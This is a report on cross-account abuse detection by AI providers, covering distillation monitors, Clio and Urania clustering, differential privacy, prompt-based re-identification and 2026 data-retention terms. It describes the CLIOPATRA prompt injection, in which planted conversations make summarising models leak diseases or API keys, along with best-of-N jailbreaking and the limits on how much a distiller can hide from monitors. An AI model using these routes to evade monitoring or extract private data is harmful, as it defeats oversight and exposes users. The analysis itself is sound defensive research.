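The forwarding software may also change the text. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into separate APIs. Half of these projects' 1,588 routes to a model rebuild the user's prompt or conversation history.

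*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 proxy services with the official APIs. Five of the services reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether these services had added text or only changed the count. If a service did add text, the provider might find the same addition in requests from many accounts.

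But legitimate businesses leave similar traces. A homework app also mixes many people's requests in one account, and a gateway that offers several companies' models has to convert prompts from one format to another. To get around the bound, a provider needs a feature that distinguishes relays from both these businesses and individual users.

### How small differences add up

When campaigns and innocent groups don't match exactly, a small but lasting difference lets the provider collect evidence from week to week. Let *D* measure the weekly difference between campaign traffic and ordinary traffic. Statisticians call it relative entropy, and it equals the average evidence that one week of a campaign adds, on a logarithmic scale. The best possible test then needs, on average, about

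$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D} \text{ weeks}$$

For example, suppose a certain pattern appears in 10% of ordinary weeks and 50% of weeks with a campaign. A week with the pattern is five times as likely during a campaign, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to the evidence. A week without the pattern is only 0.5/0.9 times as likely, which subtracts about 0.59. During a campaign the average gain is

$$D = 0.5 \times 1.61 - 0.5 \times 0.59 \approx 0.5$$

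With α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the observations are 100 times as likely with a campaign as without one. The evidence is then ln 100, or about 4.6. At 0.5 per week, reaching that level takes about 9 weeks.

If the pattern appeared in only 20% of campaign weeks, *D* would fall to about 0.04 and the wait would grow to roughly two years. The provider still learns something by waiting as long as *D* is above zero.

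In this formula, α is the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate each week is much less strict than a test with α = 1%. If the weeks are independent, the monitor has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A campaign can also be easier to detect if it lasts several weeks. The 5% limit in the earlier example applies to a single week. If matching innocent groups appear independently in 20% of weeks, the chance that they appear in three given consecutive weeks is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so a three-week campaign would stand out at the 1% level. But many innocent groups last just as long, such as a class with similar assignments all term or a company that runs the same evaluation every Monday. Duration doesn't help much in detecting relays either, because ordinary users also come back every week.

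A delay can be harmful even if the provider eventually catches the campaign. At the rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot's relay, a campaign would make about 1.9 million requests in nine weeks.

Real tests also take longer than the formula suggests, because a provider doesn't know in advance what a campaign's traffic will look like. Khilar's practical version compares each week with 320 samples of past traffic, which limits the evidence from one week to about 2.24. Two weeks give at most 4.48, just short of the 4.6 needed, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to detect. By then, the small model trained on the campaign's answers had gained 12.7 percentage points on school maths problems, compared with 8.8 after one week. Against diluted campaigns, the basic monitor took about 15 weeks during development, and in the frozen test it usually raised no alarm within 16 weeks.

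The mathematics also limits abusers. In Khilar's data, about 1.5% of ordinary requests were useful to someone distilling a model's maths skills. A group that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks would therefore send about 290 useful ones if it behaved like everyone else. It could add only about 51 more before an ideal monitor would be likely to notice. This allowance grows with the square root of the number of requests, so doubling it takes four times as many requests. But the calculation assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch, and finding those accounts was the hardest part of Khilar's experiments.

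### How well real providers fit the assumptions

Khilar assumes that network, payment and device data have failed to link the accounts. Providers can often link accounts with such data. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts connected to proxy networks, so its discovery of several relays doesn't contradict the bound.

But metadata isn't always enough. In a mixed proxy network like the one Anthropic described in February, the provider may be able to distinguish the distiller from the other customers only by the text of their queries, in which case the same limits apply within the network.

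The value of π for a real provider is unknown, though shared templates are common in software traffic. *DualMap* (2026), a paper on running models efficiently, found that 76% of requests in a workload of tools and agents shared at least the first half of their prompt with an earlier request, largely because standing instructions and tool descriptions repeat. Many of these matches may come from a single customer, so the figure doesn't measure how much different accounts resemble each other.

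Exact matching is probably rare, except perhaps for relays. Even the campaign that Khilar designed to be hardest to detect left some trace. The most robust monitor almost never raised an alarm over it, but 97% of the time it scored a random sample containing the campaign higher than a random innocent one. A test that adds up evidence over many weeks might catch the campaign, though Khilar didn't run one. But part of the difference came from the way Khilar assembled the accounts, since even accounts filled with random real requests ranked above innocent traffic 88% of the time.

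The detection-time formula also assumes that weeks are independent and that ordinary traffic stays stable, but exams, holidays and new models all disrupt that traffic. Even a long history doesn't protect against contaminated past weeks, because a campaign present in more than 1% of the past samples may itself set the 1% threshold.

### What information beyond the text adds and costs

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a service can't infer from requests alone whether users it hasn't linked are pooling the answers. Fifty kettle reviews may go to fifty shops or all end up with one spammer, and this difference arises only after the reviews leave the provider. Better embeddings, summaries or classifiers can't reveal it, because they work from the same requests.

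Recognisable accounts can greatly reduce the share of innocent requests that a monitor must refuse. In a simulation in the same paper, an ideal monitor knew exactly what each request was for. To stop every harmful project, it had to refuse about 0.8% of comparable innocent requests when innocent users kept returning under recognisable accounts, and 17.5% when it could not recognise those users either. These figures assume that nobody retries a refused request, so they are too favourable for a real service.

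Payment data can help by making innocent matches rarer. Suppose innocent groups match a campaign's requests in 20% of weeks, but only one in 40 of the matching groups also pays with a batch of disposable cards, as the campaign does. The probability of a full match is then 0.5%, which is below an α of 1%, so the matching bound no longer rules out reliable detection. The improvement depends on how rare the extra signal is among innocent groups with similar requests.

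To get this benefit, the provider has to keep and compare everyone's payment records, and almost all of those people are innocent. The provider also learns more about each person, because linking records lets it connect questions that someone may have deliberately asked from separate accounts.

Authorisation lets a provider decide in advance who may use a risky ability, so it doesn't have to recognise a suspicious group afterwards. For example, it might offer advanced help with hacking only to verified security testers. But it has to ask people who they are and why they want access, and it turns away those who can't or won't answer.

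Some designs are meant to limit misuse without linking requests. *STAR* (2026) warns that usage limits based on identity let a service track its users, including people who ask an AI about their health. It proposes an anonymous rate limiter that relies on protected hardware. This could cap how much each customer sends without building a profile of them, but it would also leave investigators without a link between accounts.

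Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials of this kind among the possible defences, but note that such measures make access harder and can still be evaded. Anyone who can obtain many credentials can get around a per-credential limit by spreading their use across them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create fake credentials, and operations that may exploit people who provide biometric data. Identity checks still make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, but they require honest customers to hand over their own documents, which a well-funded abuser can avoid by buying someone else's.

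## Tests of privacy leakage and re-identification

Comparing requests across accounts can harm an innocent user in three ways. A summary of a cluster can reveal private facts about someone in it, grouping can show that two accounts belong to the same person, and an investigator can read the conversations. Researchers have tested the first two on public and synthetic conversations, but providers have published almost nothing that would let outsiders measure the harm from investigators reading conversations.

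### What Clio's own audit measured

In the audit of 5,000 conversations described earlier, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's cluster descriptions. The auditing model scored each text from 1, if it could identify one person, to 5, if it could identify nobody. A score of 3 means a text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which is acceptable under Clio's criteria. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and a few scored 4.

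The scale doesn't account for what a reader may already know. A description of a 28-year-old woman with a lung disease fits many thousands of women, but it could reveal a lot to someone who knows that a particular 28-year-old asked Claude about her cough. About half of the 1,237 examples Anthropic used to test the auditor contained invented private details such as names and addresses. The auditor's high score on them is good evidence that it recognises obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it recognises combinations of ordinary details.

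### An attacker who knows the victim

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), first published in March, tested Clio against an attacker who knows the victim's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out which of 47 possible diseases the victim has. The attacker can plant conversations in the service that are designed to make Clio's models reveal the disease in a cluster description, and can read the descriptions once they are public.

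The team attacked its own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. It generated 100 medical conversations from invented patients and hid each one among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. An attacker who guessed from age, gender and symptom alone named the right disease in 22% of cases. The table shows the attack's results when different model families ran Clio.

| Models running Clio | Right disease when the attacker always answers | Cases with a confident answer | Confident answers that were right |
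|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models. The figure was 17% for Claude, which Anthropic uses to run Clio. That is still a serious leak, because the attacker knows which answers to trust.

Larger samples gave more protection. With 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000, the attacker got a confident answer in only 2% of the Claude cases, even knowing five symptoms. All of these answers were right, while guessing was right about 53% of the time.

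Clio's safeguards did poorly. The small Claude model was instructed to leave out private information, but its summaries contained the disease in 49 of 100 cases. In a test with five known symptoms, the attack extracted diseases from 163 cluster descriptions across the four families, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, often on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common details. A stronger model did no better as auditor.

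The team also built a version whose descriptions were meant to look harmless to a human reviewer, but did not test it on any reviewers. In another variant, the attacker extracted secret API keys from 56 of 100 programming conversations. Those conversations included instructions to the model to keep the keys exactly as written, which made the task easier.

Kairouz works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and co-authored Urania, an alternative to Clio. These ties could have influenced which system the team chose to attack, but they probably didn't affect the success rates, because the team checked each answer against a known disease.

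The attack worked because Clio's models followed instructions inside the conversations they were summarising. This is also a problem for detecting abuse, because a network could try to make its own summaries look harmless.

### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They write that the company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio.

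In August 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders more access to Clio's results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers saw only clusters and counts, which Anthropic also published.

Anthropic first gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Its staff had also checked every cluster by hand and altered or removed about 2–3%.

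The specialists worked from finished clusters, so they didn't test an attack in which someone plants conversations. Anthropic considers that attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker wouldn't know a study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass human review.

Sampling is the best of these defences. Suppose a study uses one conversation in 1,000 and an attacker needs 50 planted conversations in the sample. The attacker would have to send about 50,000, and the victim's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included.

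Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's analysis covers a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but not one person who is both. This is a gap, although knowing the design wouldn't get the victim's conversation into the sample.

An attack on one chosen person therefore looks impractical at Anthropic's scale. The results are more worrying for a company that runs a similar tool on every conversation of a few thousand employees. Annamalai and colleagues argue that comparable tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable, but they haven't tested attacks on those tools.

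### Summaries that quote users

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026) measured a simpler kind of leak. It planted strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. It then clustered the conversations and checked whether any of the strings appeared word for word in the summaries, which quoted examples from each cluster.

The summaries leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked (2.8%), so the risk to any one person was small.

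Mehta reduced the leaks to zero by publishing only clusters with at least 25 conversations and filtering out text that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. This result isn't very informative, because the filter had been given the patterns of the planted strings. Mehta also didn't test the two safeguards separately, so we can't tell whether the minimum size helped prevent leaks, though it did reduce the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

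These leak rates don't apply to Clio, which writes new descriptions instead of quoting users. Mehta's filter also wouldn't have stopped CLIOPATRA, because the name of a disease doesn't look like an identifier.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests like these can find only the leaks that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A program *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

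$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of conversations about bankruptcy. Twenty people other than Anna asked about it, so the true count is 21 if Anna asked too and 20 if she didn't. The provider adds noise that is 0 with 46% probability, +1 or −1 with 17% probability each, and larger values with smaller probabilities.

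If the published count is 21, the noise was 0 if Anna asked and +1 if she didn't. Noise of 0 is 46/17, or about 2.7, times as likely as noise of +1. That ratio is about e¹, so the count has an ε of 1. Someone who knew about the other twenty people and thought there was a 50% chance that Anna had asked would raise that to 73% after seeing the count. The table shows how far the same suspicion could rise for other values of ε, if δ is negligible.

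| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 17 | 24 million | almost 100% |

### Urania and the loss of detail

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio with this guarantee. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system turns the summary into an embedding.
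2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most common.
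5. A model writes a description of the cluster from these keywords alone.

The last model is not given any conversations, so its description can't reveal more about anyone than the noisy keywords do. A disease that only one person mentioned would be unlikely to appear among those keywords.

The descriptions lose a lot of detail as a result. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. Urania formed about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics at the weakest privacy setting, but formed about 300 and covered 8% at the strongest.

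Adding up the parameters of all the noisy steps gives an ε of about 17 for the weakest setting and 5 for the strongest. Even the strongest setting could in theory let an attacker go from 50% to more than 99% confidence in a suspicion, although a real attacker might learn much less.

When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's in 62–70% of cases, but it gave both an average score below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference doesn't mean much. An investigator would learn little from descriptions this vague. If "kettle" weren't on the keyword list, the fifty-account review network might appear only as part of a cluster about marketing.

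Liu and colleagues also tested whether an observer could tell from the summaries if a dataset included one particular medical conversation. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio; guessing would give 0.5. With only 200 runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

CLIOPATRA provides better evidence that the noise helps. Against Urania with an ε of 25, 15–51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. With an ε of 50, 58–100% were right. An ε of 25 formally guarantees almost no privacy, so the noise gave more protection in practice than the formal guarantee.

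Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation rather than a person. For someone with ten conversations in the data, an ε of 1 becomes 10, and the largest possible ratio rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

This weakens the guarantee for frequent users, but it also means a large network can remain visible. Noise of one or two conversations is enough to hide Anna but too small to hide a thousand extra kettle reviews. A provider could use a private count to notice unusual activity, but not to identify the accounts responsible.

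### Recognising people by their prompts

Some people use anonymising services that forward their prompts to an AI provider without names, network addresses or other metadata, but the provider still sees the text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the provider could recognise who wrote a prompt from the text alone.

The study used 172,509 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users and 3,989 SWE-Chat conversations between 146 programmers and coding agents. The researchers removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the programmers' prompts. They then treated the most recent quarter of the conversations in each dataset as anonymous and compared their embeddings with those of earlier conversations by known authors. The simplest method assigns each anonymous conversation to the author of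 the closest earlier one, or labels it "unknown" if none is close enough.

The team set the threshold so that the method wrongly matched 10% of the people who weren't in the earlier data. At that threshold, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the programmers who were in that data, and for up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing identified less than 5% of the programmers and at most 1% of the WildChat users.

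The result for programmers is based on only about 30 people, many of whom had probably kept working on the same projects. The WildChat test covered roughly 500 to 1,500 people and is closer to ordinary chatbot use. Matching became harder as the earlier data got older. More earlier data didn't necessarily help, because it also added more people to choose from.

Pham and colleagues also tried to group anonymous conversations by author without identifying anyone. Their score combined the share of a group that came from one person with the share of that person's conversations that were in the group. For example, if a group of eight conversations includes four of a woman's ten, the shares are 50% and 40%, and the combined score is 0.44. The methods scored about 0.4–0.6 overall, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines. The groups contained many mistakes but were much better than chance.

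Rewriting the prompts did little to prevent identification. One tool pushed everyone's writing towards the same formal style, and another replaced names with placeholders and removed habits such as emoji and unusual capitals. Neither hides repeated questions about the same obscure software. The test also counted a person as identified if the method linked even one of their conversations, so a defence had to protect all of them. A third tool added text designed to mislead the embedding model, which made grouping harder but didn't meaningfully reduce the number of people identified.

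### Linking innocent accounts

Khilar used a similar idea to find the rest of a distillation campaign, starting from a few known accounts. A provider that can recognise an abuser who returns under a new name can also recognise a nurse who keeps a second account for questions about her own addiction, or an employee who uses one to prepare a complaint against his employer. Both may have opened the second account so that nobody would link it to their first.

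Many of the links would also be wrong. Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymising service, and the provider has earlier conversations from 1,000 of them. At the rates in the WildChat test, it would correctly identify about 100 people and wrongly match 900 of the other 9,000. It might also match some of the 1,000 to the wrong person, so at most one match in ten would be right. If the provider used these links to extend bans, it would mostly ban people with no connection to the abuse. A wrong link can also harm privacy, for instance by attributing the nurse's addiction to a stranger.

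If the provider accepted only very close matches, it could still link a network that uses one template while sparing most innocent people. Relays and diluted campaigns look much more like ordinary use, so to link their accounts by text alone, the provider would have to accept weaker matches and would link more innocent people too. Pham and colleagues measured what a provider could do, and found no evidence that any provider links ordinary users in this way.

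### Why enforcement can't have the same guarantee

Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees who use Clio for research get no access to raw conversations. But in safety runs, as described earlier, authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy analysis Anthropic published in August explicitly excludes the company's internal use of Clio.

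The two uses are also connected, because when a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company gives the aggregated data to its enforcement team. Even if the data doesn't identify anyone, it can prompt a search in which staff read individual conversations.

Anthropic could tighten these arrangements, but it couldn't give enforcement a strong guarantee of differential privacy. To see why, apply the definition to the event "the provider bans account A", and let the two datasets differ only in A's requests, which are abusive in one and harmless in the other. If *c* is the probability of a ban in the first case and *f* the probability in the second, then

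$$c \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

If a detector satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, and the provider wrongly bans 0.01% of innocent accounts, it can catch at most 0.027% of abusive ones. To catch 90%, it would have to ban at least a third of innocent accounts. Catching 90% while wrongly banning only 0.01% requires an ε of at least 9.1, which gives little privacy protection. Strong differential privacy conflicts with useful detection because it limits how much the result can depend on any one account's behavior.

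*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". It avoids the conflict by publishing noisy statistics about outliers without identifying them. *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) likewise says that existing privacy definitions don't allow good accuracy in this kind of analysis. The same researchers had introduced another definition, "sensitive privacy", in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, for cases where a record is anomalous only in comparison with others.

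*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that searches a social network for targets, such as members of a terrorist group, and guarantees privacy only to everyone else. The method starts from a known target, investigates that person's contacts, and continues from any new targets it finds. When it runs out of contacts, it uses a noisy measure of closeness to decide whom to investigate next. It publishes only the list of targets, and the guarantee limits how much this list can reveal about other people's connections.

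The loss of privacy grows with the number of separate groups the search finds, not with the number of people it investigates. In experiments on a network of 235,710 film actors with artificial targets, each group after the first added 0.05 to ε. Finding ten groups would give an ε of 0.45, which means the probability of any result could rise by a factor of at most about 1.6. The private search found almost as many targets as a search without noise when most targets belonged to one large group, but it fell further behind when they were spread over several smaller groups.

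An AI provider might try something similar on its account graph, but two assumptions don't fit. Kearns and colleagues assume that being a target is a fixed fact and that it is separate from the private data. A provider has to judge whether an account is abusive, largely from the account's requests, which are the data that need protection.

Kearns and colleagues' definition also doesn't count being investigated as a loss of privacy. They point out that a search that investigated everybody would get a perfect ε of 0, because its list of targets wouldn't depend on anyone's connections. The guarantee can therefore keep the published list from exposing an innocent person's contacts, but an investigator could still read that person's conversations.

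### Partial remedies

With staged access, staff read fewer innocent people's conversations. Software could compare everyone's requests, a model could summarise only the suspicious clusters, and a reviewer could then read a few excerpts with the names removed. The provider would reveal an account's owner to the reviewer only if the excerpts supported the suspicion.

If staff also waited for a second signal, such as a shared payment card, they would open far fewer innocent accounts. They would also miss half of the abusive accounts they could have found, as in the earlier example with a million accounts. A school class could still be flagged as a group at every stage.

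Private computation uses cryptography to compare data while keeping most of it hidden. *A Framework of Privacy Preserving Anomaly Detection* proposes a system in which an authority can trace users who misbehave, honest users stay anonymous, and no organisation can identify anyone on its own. Two AI providers could in principle use private computation to find payment cards that both have banned, without revealing their other customers to each other. But cryptography can't correct a detector's mistakes, so the system will also identify any honest customer the detector wrongly flags.

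An audit log records who opened which conversation, when and why. Mehta recommends these logs, along with access controls and limits on retention, for systems that analyse conversations. A log may discourage staff from opening conversations without a good reason, but it can't undo the harm once someone has read a private message.

The log would also let a provider report how many people's conversations its staff read for each abuser they found. If staff opened 5,000 accounts and banned 500, they would have read the conversations of nine people they didn't ban for every one they did. The log would be sensitive, because it lists everyone the company has suspected. It would also be a weak safeguard if only the investigators' own team checked it.

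## Rules on retention, human review and disclosure

A provider can compare this week's requests with last week's only if it has kept some record of last week's, such as the text, embeddings, classifier scores or metadata. Each type of record supports a different kind of comparison, and each contains information about the customer that an investigator, a thief or a court could obtain.

### What remains after deletion

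Full text is the most useful. A model can read several suspicious conversations together, and a reviewer can check whether an accusation is fair.

A provider that deletes text but keeps its embeddings can still find requests with similar meanings. It may also be able to recognise people, so embeddings are not an anonymous substitute for text. Pham and colleagues used embeddings of earlier conversations to identify who wrote some anonymous ones.

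Classifier scores reveal less than the conversations they rate, but providers can keep them longer. If a classifier flags a business customer's conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* In the last five of those seven years, the company could have a record that a nurse's question about lethal doses looked dangerous, but no text showing why she asked.

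Metadata can show that fifty accounts share a payment card, or that a law firm sent ten times its usual traffic on the night before a merger, but not that the fifty accounts share a prompt template.

Zero data retention usually covers only prompts and outputs. Anthropic still keeps classifier results under these agreements and can store text where needed to combat misuse. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google still records billing and operational data, such as request length, for OpenAI models with zero retention.

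### Terms for API customers in 2026

Most providers that store ordinary requests keep them for about a month. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if legally required or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days.

Microsoft stores samples of suspicious traffic for human review, but its documentation gives no retention period. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), an employee who moderates the company's help forum, gave a limit of 30 days.

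The most capable models often have separate terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude models that require retention, and AWS's *Data retention* explains how customers of its Bedrock service can allow or refuse storage. The table gives the date of each set of terms, because several changed during the year.

| Service and date of terms | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Who may read it | Zero data retention |
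|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if law or safety requires | Staff, in some cases | With approval |
| Anthropic, most models, 8 June 2026 | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Authorised safety staff | With approval |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, 24 Nov 2026 | At least 30 days | Longer during an investigation | A few approved reviewers | Temporary, for eligible Fable customers |
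| Microsoft, models sold by Azure, 1 May 2026 | Samples of suspicious traffic; no period given | No period given | Authorised employees | With approval |
| Google, Gemini API, 13 Feb 2026 | 55 days | No separate period | Authorised employees, if flagged | Not described |
| Google Cloud, most Google models, 23 Nov 2026 | No abuse log | Up to 90 days | Authorised employees | No abuse log under a master agreement |
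| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), 23 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Nobody under a master agreement; otherwise authorised employees, if flagged | See below |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and OpenAI's flagship models, 23 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Authorised employees, if flagged | If the model's developer approves |
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8, 23 Nov 2026 | None | None | Nobody | Standard |
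| AWS, most OpenAI models, 4 Nov 2026 (European edition) | None | Up to 30 days | Software only | On request, if eligible |
| AWS, Claude Fable, 23 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | No separate period | AWS staff | Eligible customers, until 31 Dec 2026 |

Large customers have the best chance of avoiding storage. Microsoft offers to turn off human review only for customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from most abuse logging of its own models. A freelance journalist with one API key is unlikely to qualify for either exemption.

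The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) can also mislead. Google stores text from the cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Argon in 30-day logs and analyses it with software, yet it says the logs meet "ZDR standards" for customers with a master agreement, because they stay inside the customer's environment and no human reviews them.

Providers keep some data even from customers approved for zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, since US law requires it to report such material. Its zero retention also doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs or stored conversations. When a Google Cloud customer connects a model to Google Search, Google keeps the queries in its logs for up to three days.

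### How more capable models changed the rules

The biggest change of the year was the 30-day retention requirement that Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the requirement from June 9, 2026, including to business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

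Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Some customers objected quickly. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. To use Fable 5 through Amazon, customers at first had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS has since dropped this condition and now keeps the data itself, and its own staff carry out the review that Anthropic requires.

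The arrangement differs between cloud providers. Google's terms require Fable 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic, although Anthropic says on its page that the retained data stay in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there. For Azure, Microsoft says that Anthropic itself runs the Claude models and processes the data.

In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy, but reported that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks.

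Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for internal applications. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it applied the 30-day rule to it too.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ordinary zero retention from a particular customer's use of a model, after written notice. It may then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

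### What a monitor loses without stored text

Under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and a provider that keeps the classifier scores can notice a customer who repeatedly asks for something dangerous. Microsoft warns only that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

The provider loses the ability to compare requests that look harmless. The kettle-review network from the first section would leave only fifty lists of low scores, and a thief who splits one hacking project into harmless-looking tasks would leave little more.

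Spammers are unlikely to get approval for zero retention, so stolen keys are probably the more serious problem. Suppose a thief spreads one project over keys stolen from 50 companies. If the provider retains text from all of them, it can compare 1,225 pairs of accounts (50 × 49 / 2). If 25 of the companies have zero retention, it can compare only 300 pairs, about a quarter as many. The provider might still discover the project from those pairs, but it would have no text showing that the other 25 companies were also victims.

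Thirty days of data may also be too little for some methods. Khilar's distillation monitor needs 35 days of traffic to compare one week with the previous four. A provider could keep weekly averages and running scores after deleting the text. That would preserve some of the method's ability to detect distillation and reveal less about each person, but a reviewer would have no text to read if the score raised an alarm.

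### Leaving the data with the customer

The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep the comparison while giving up custody of the text. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the process works roughly like this:

1. The customer's text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
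2. OpenAI's software analyses related requests together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to send OpenAI evidence, for instance to appeal.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design. Software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 companies, many of which must follow strict rules on who may see legal or medical material.

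This improves privacy, but the provider's software still reads the text. Customers have to trust that it reports only what the company says it reports. An independent audit of the software would be more convincing than a promise about employees.

These designs suit a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. They work less well when the customer is the abuser, because the customer would learn from an alert that the software had detected something.

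It's also unclear how well the software works across companies. Both announcements mention misuse spread over several accounts, but neither explains whether the software can compare one customer's text with another's. If it can't, OpenAI might learn that two banks had hacking alerts on the same day, but not that both alerts involved the same unfinished program.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's system doesn't cover its consumer plans, which never had zero retention.

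### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks let a provider link accounts without comparing their prompts. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves before using certain advanced models. A person has to submit a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

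That limit makes a network of fifty verified accounts much harder to build, because it needs many different documents. But a document identifies the person who opened an account, who may not be the person using it. Someone with a stolen key, for instance, can use an account that its owner has already verified.

Checks like these can exclude refugees without valid papers, people from unsupported countries who now live elsewhere, and anyone who can't safely attach their name to their questions. A consultant who sets up accounts for several clients could run into the 90-day limit for an innocent reason.

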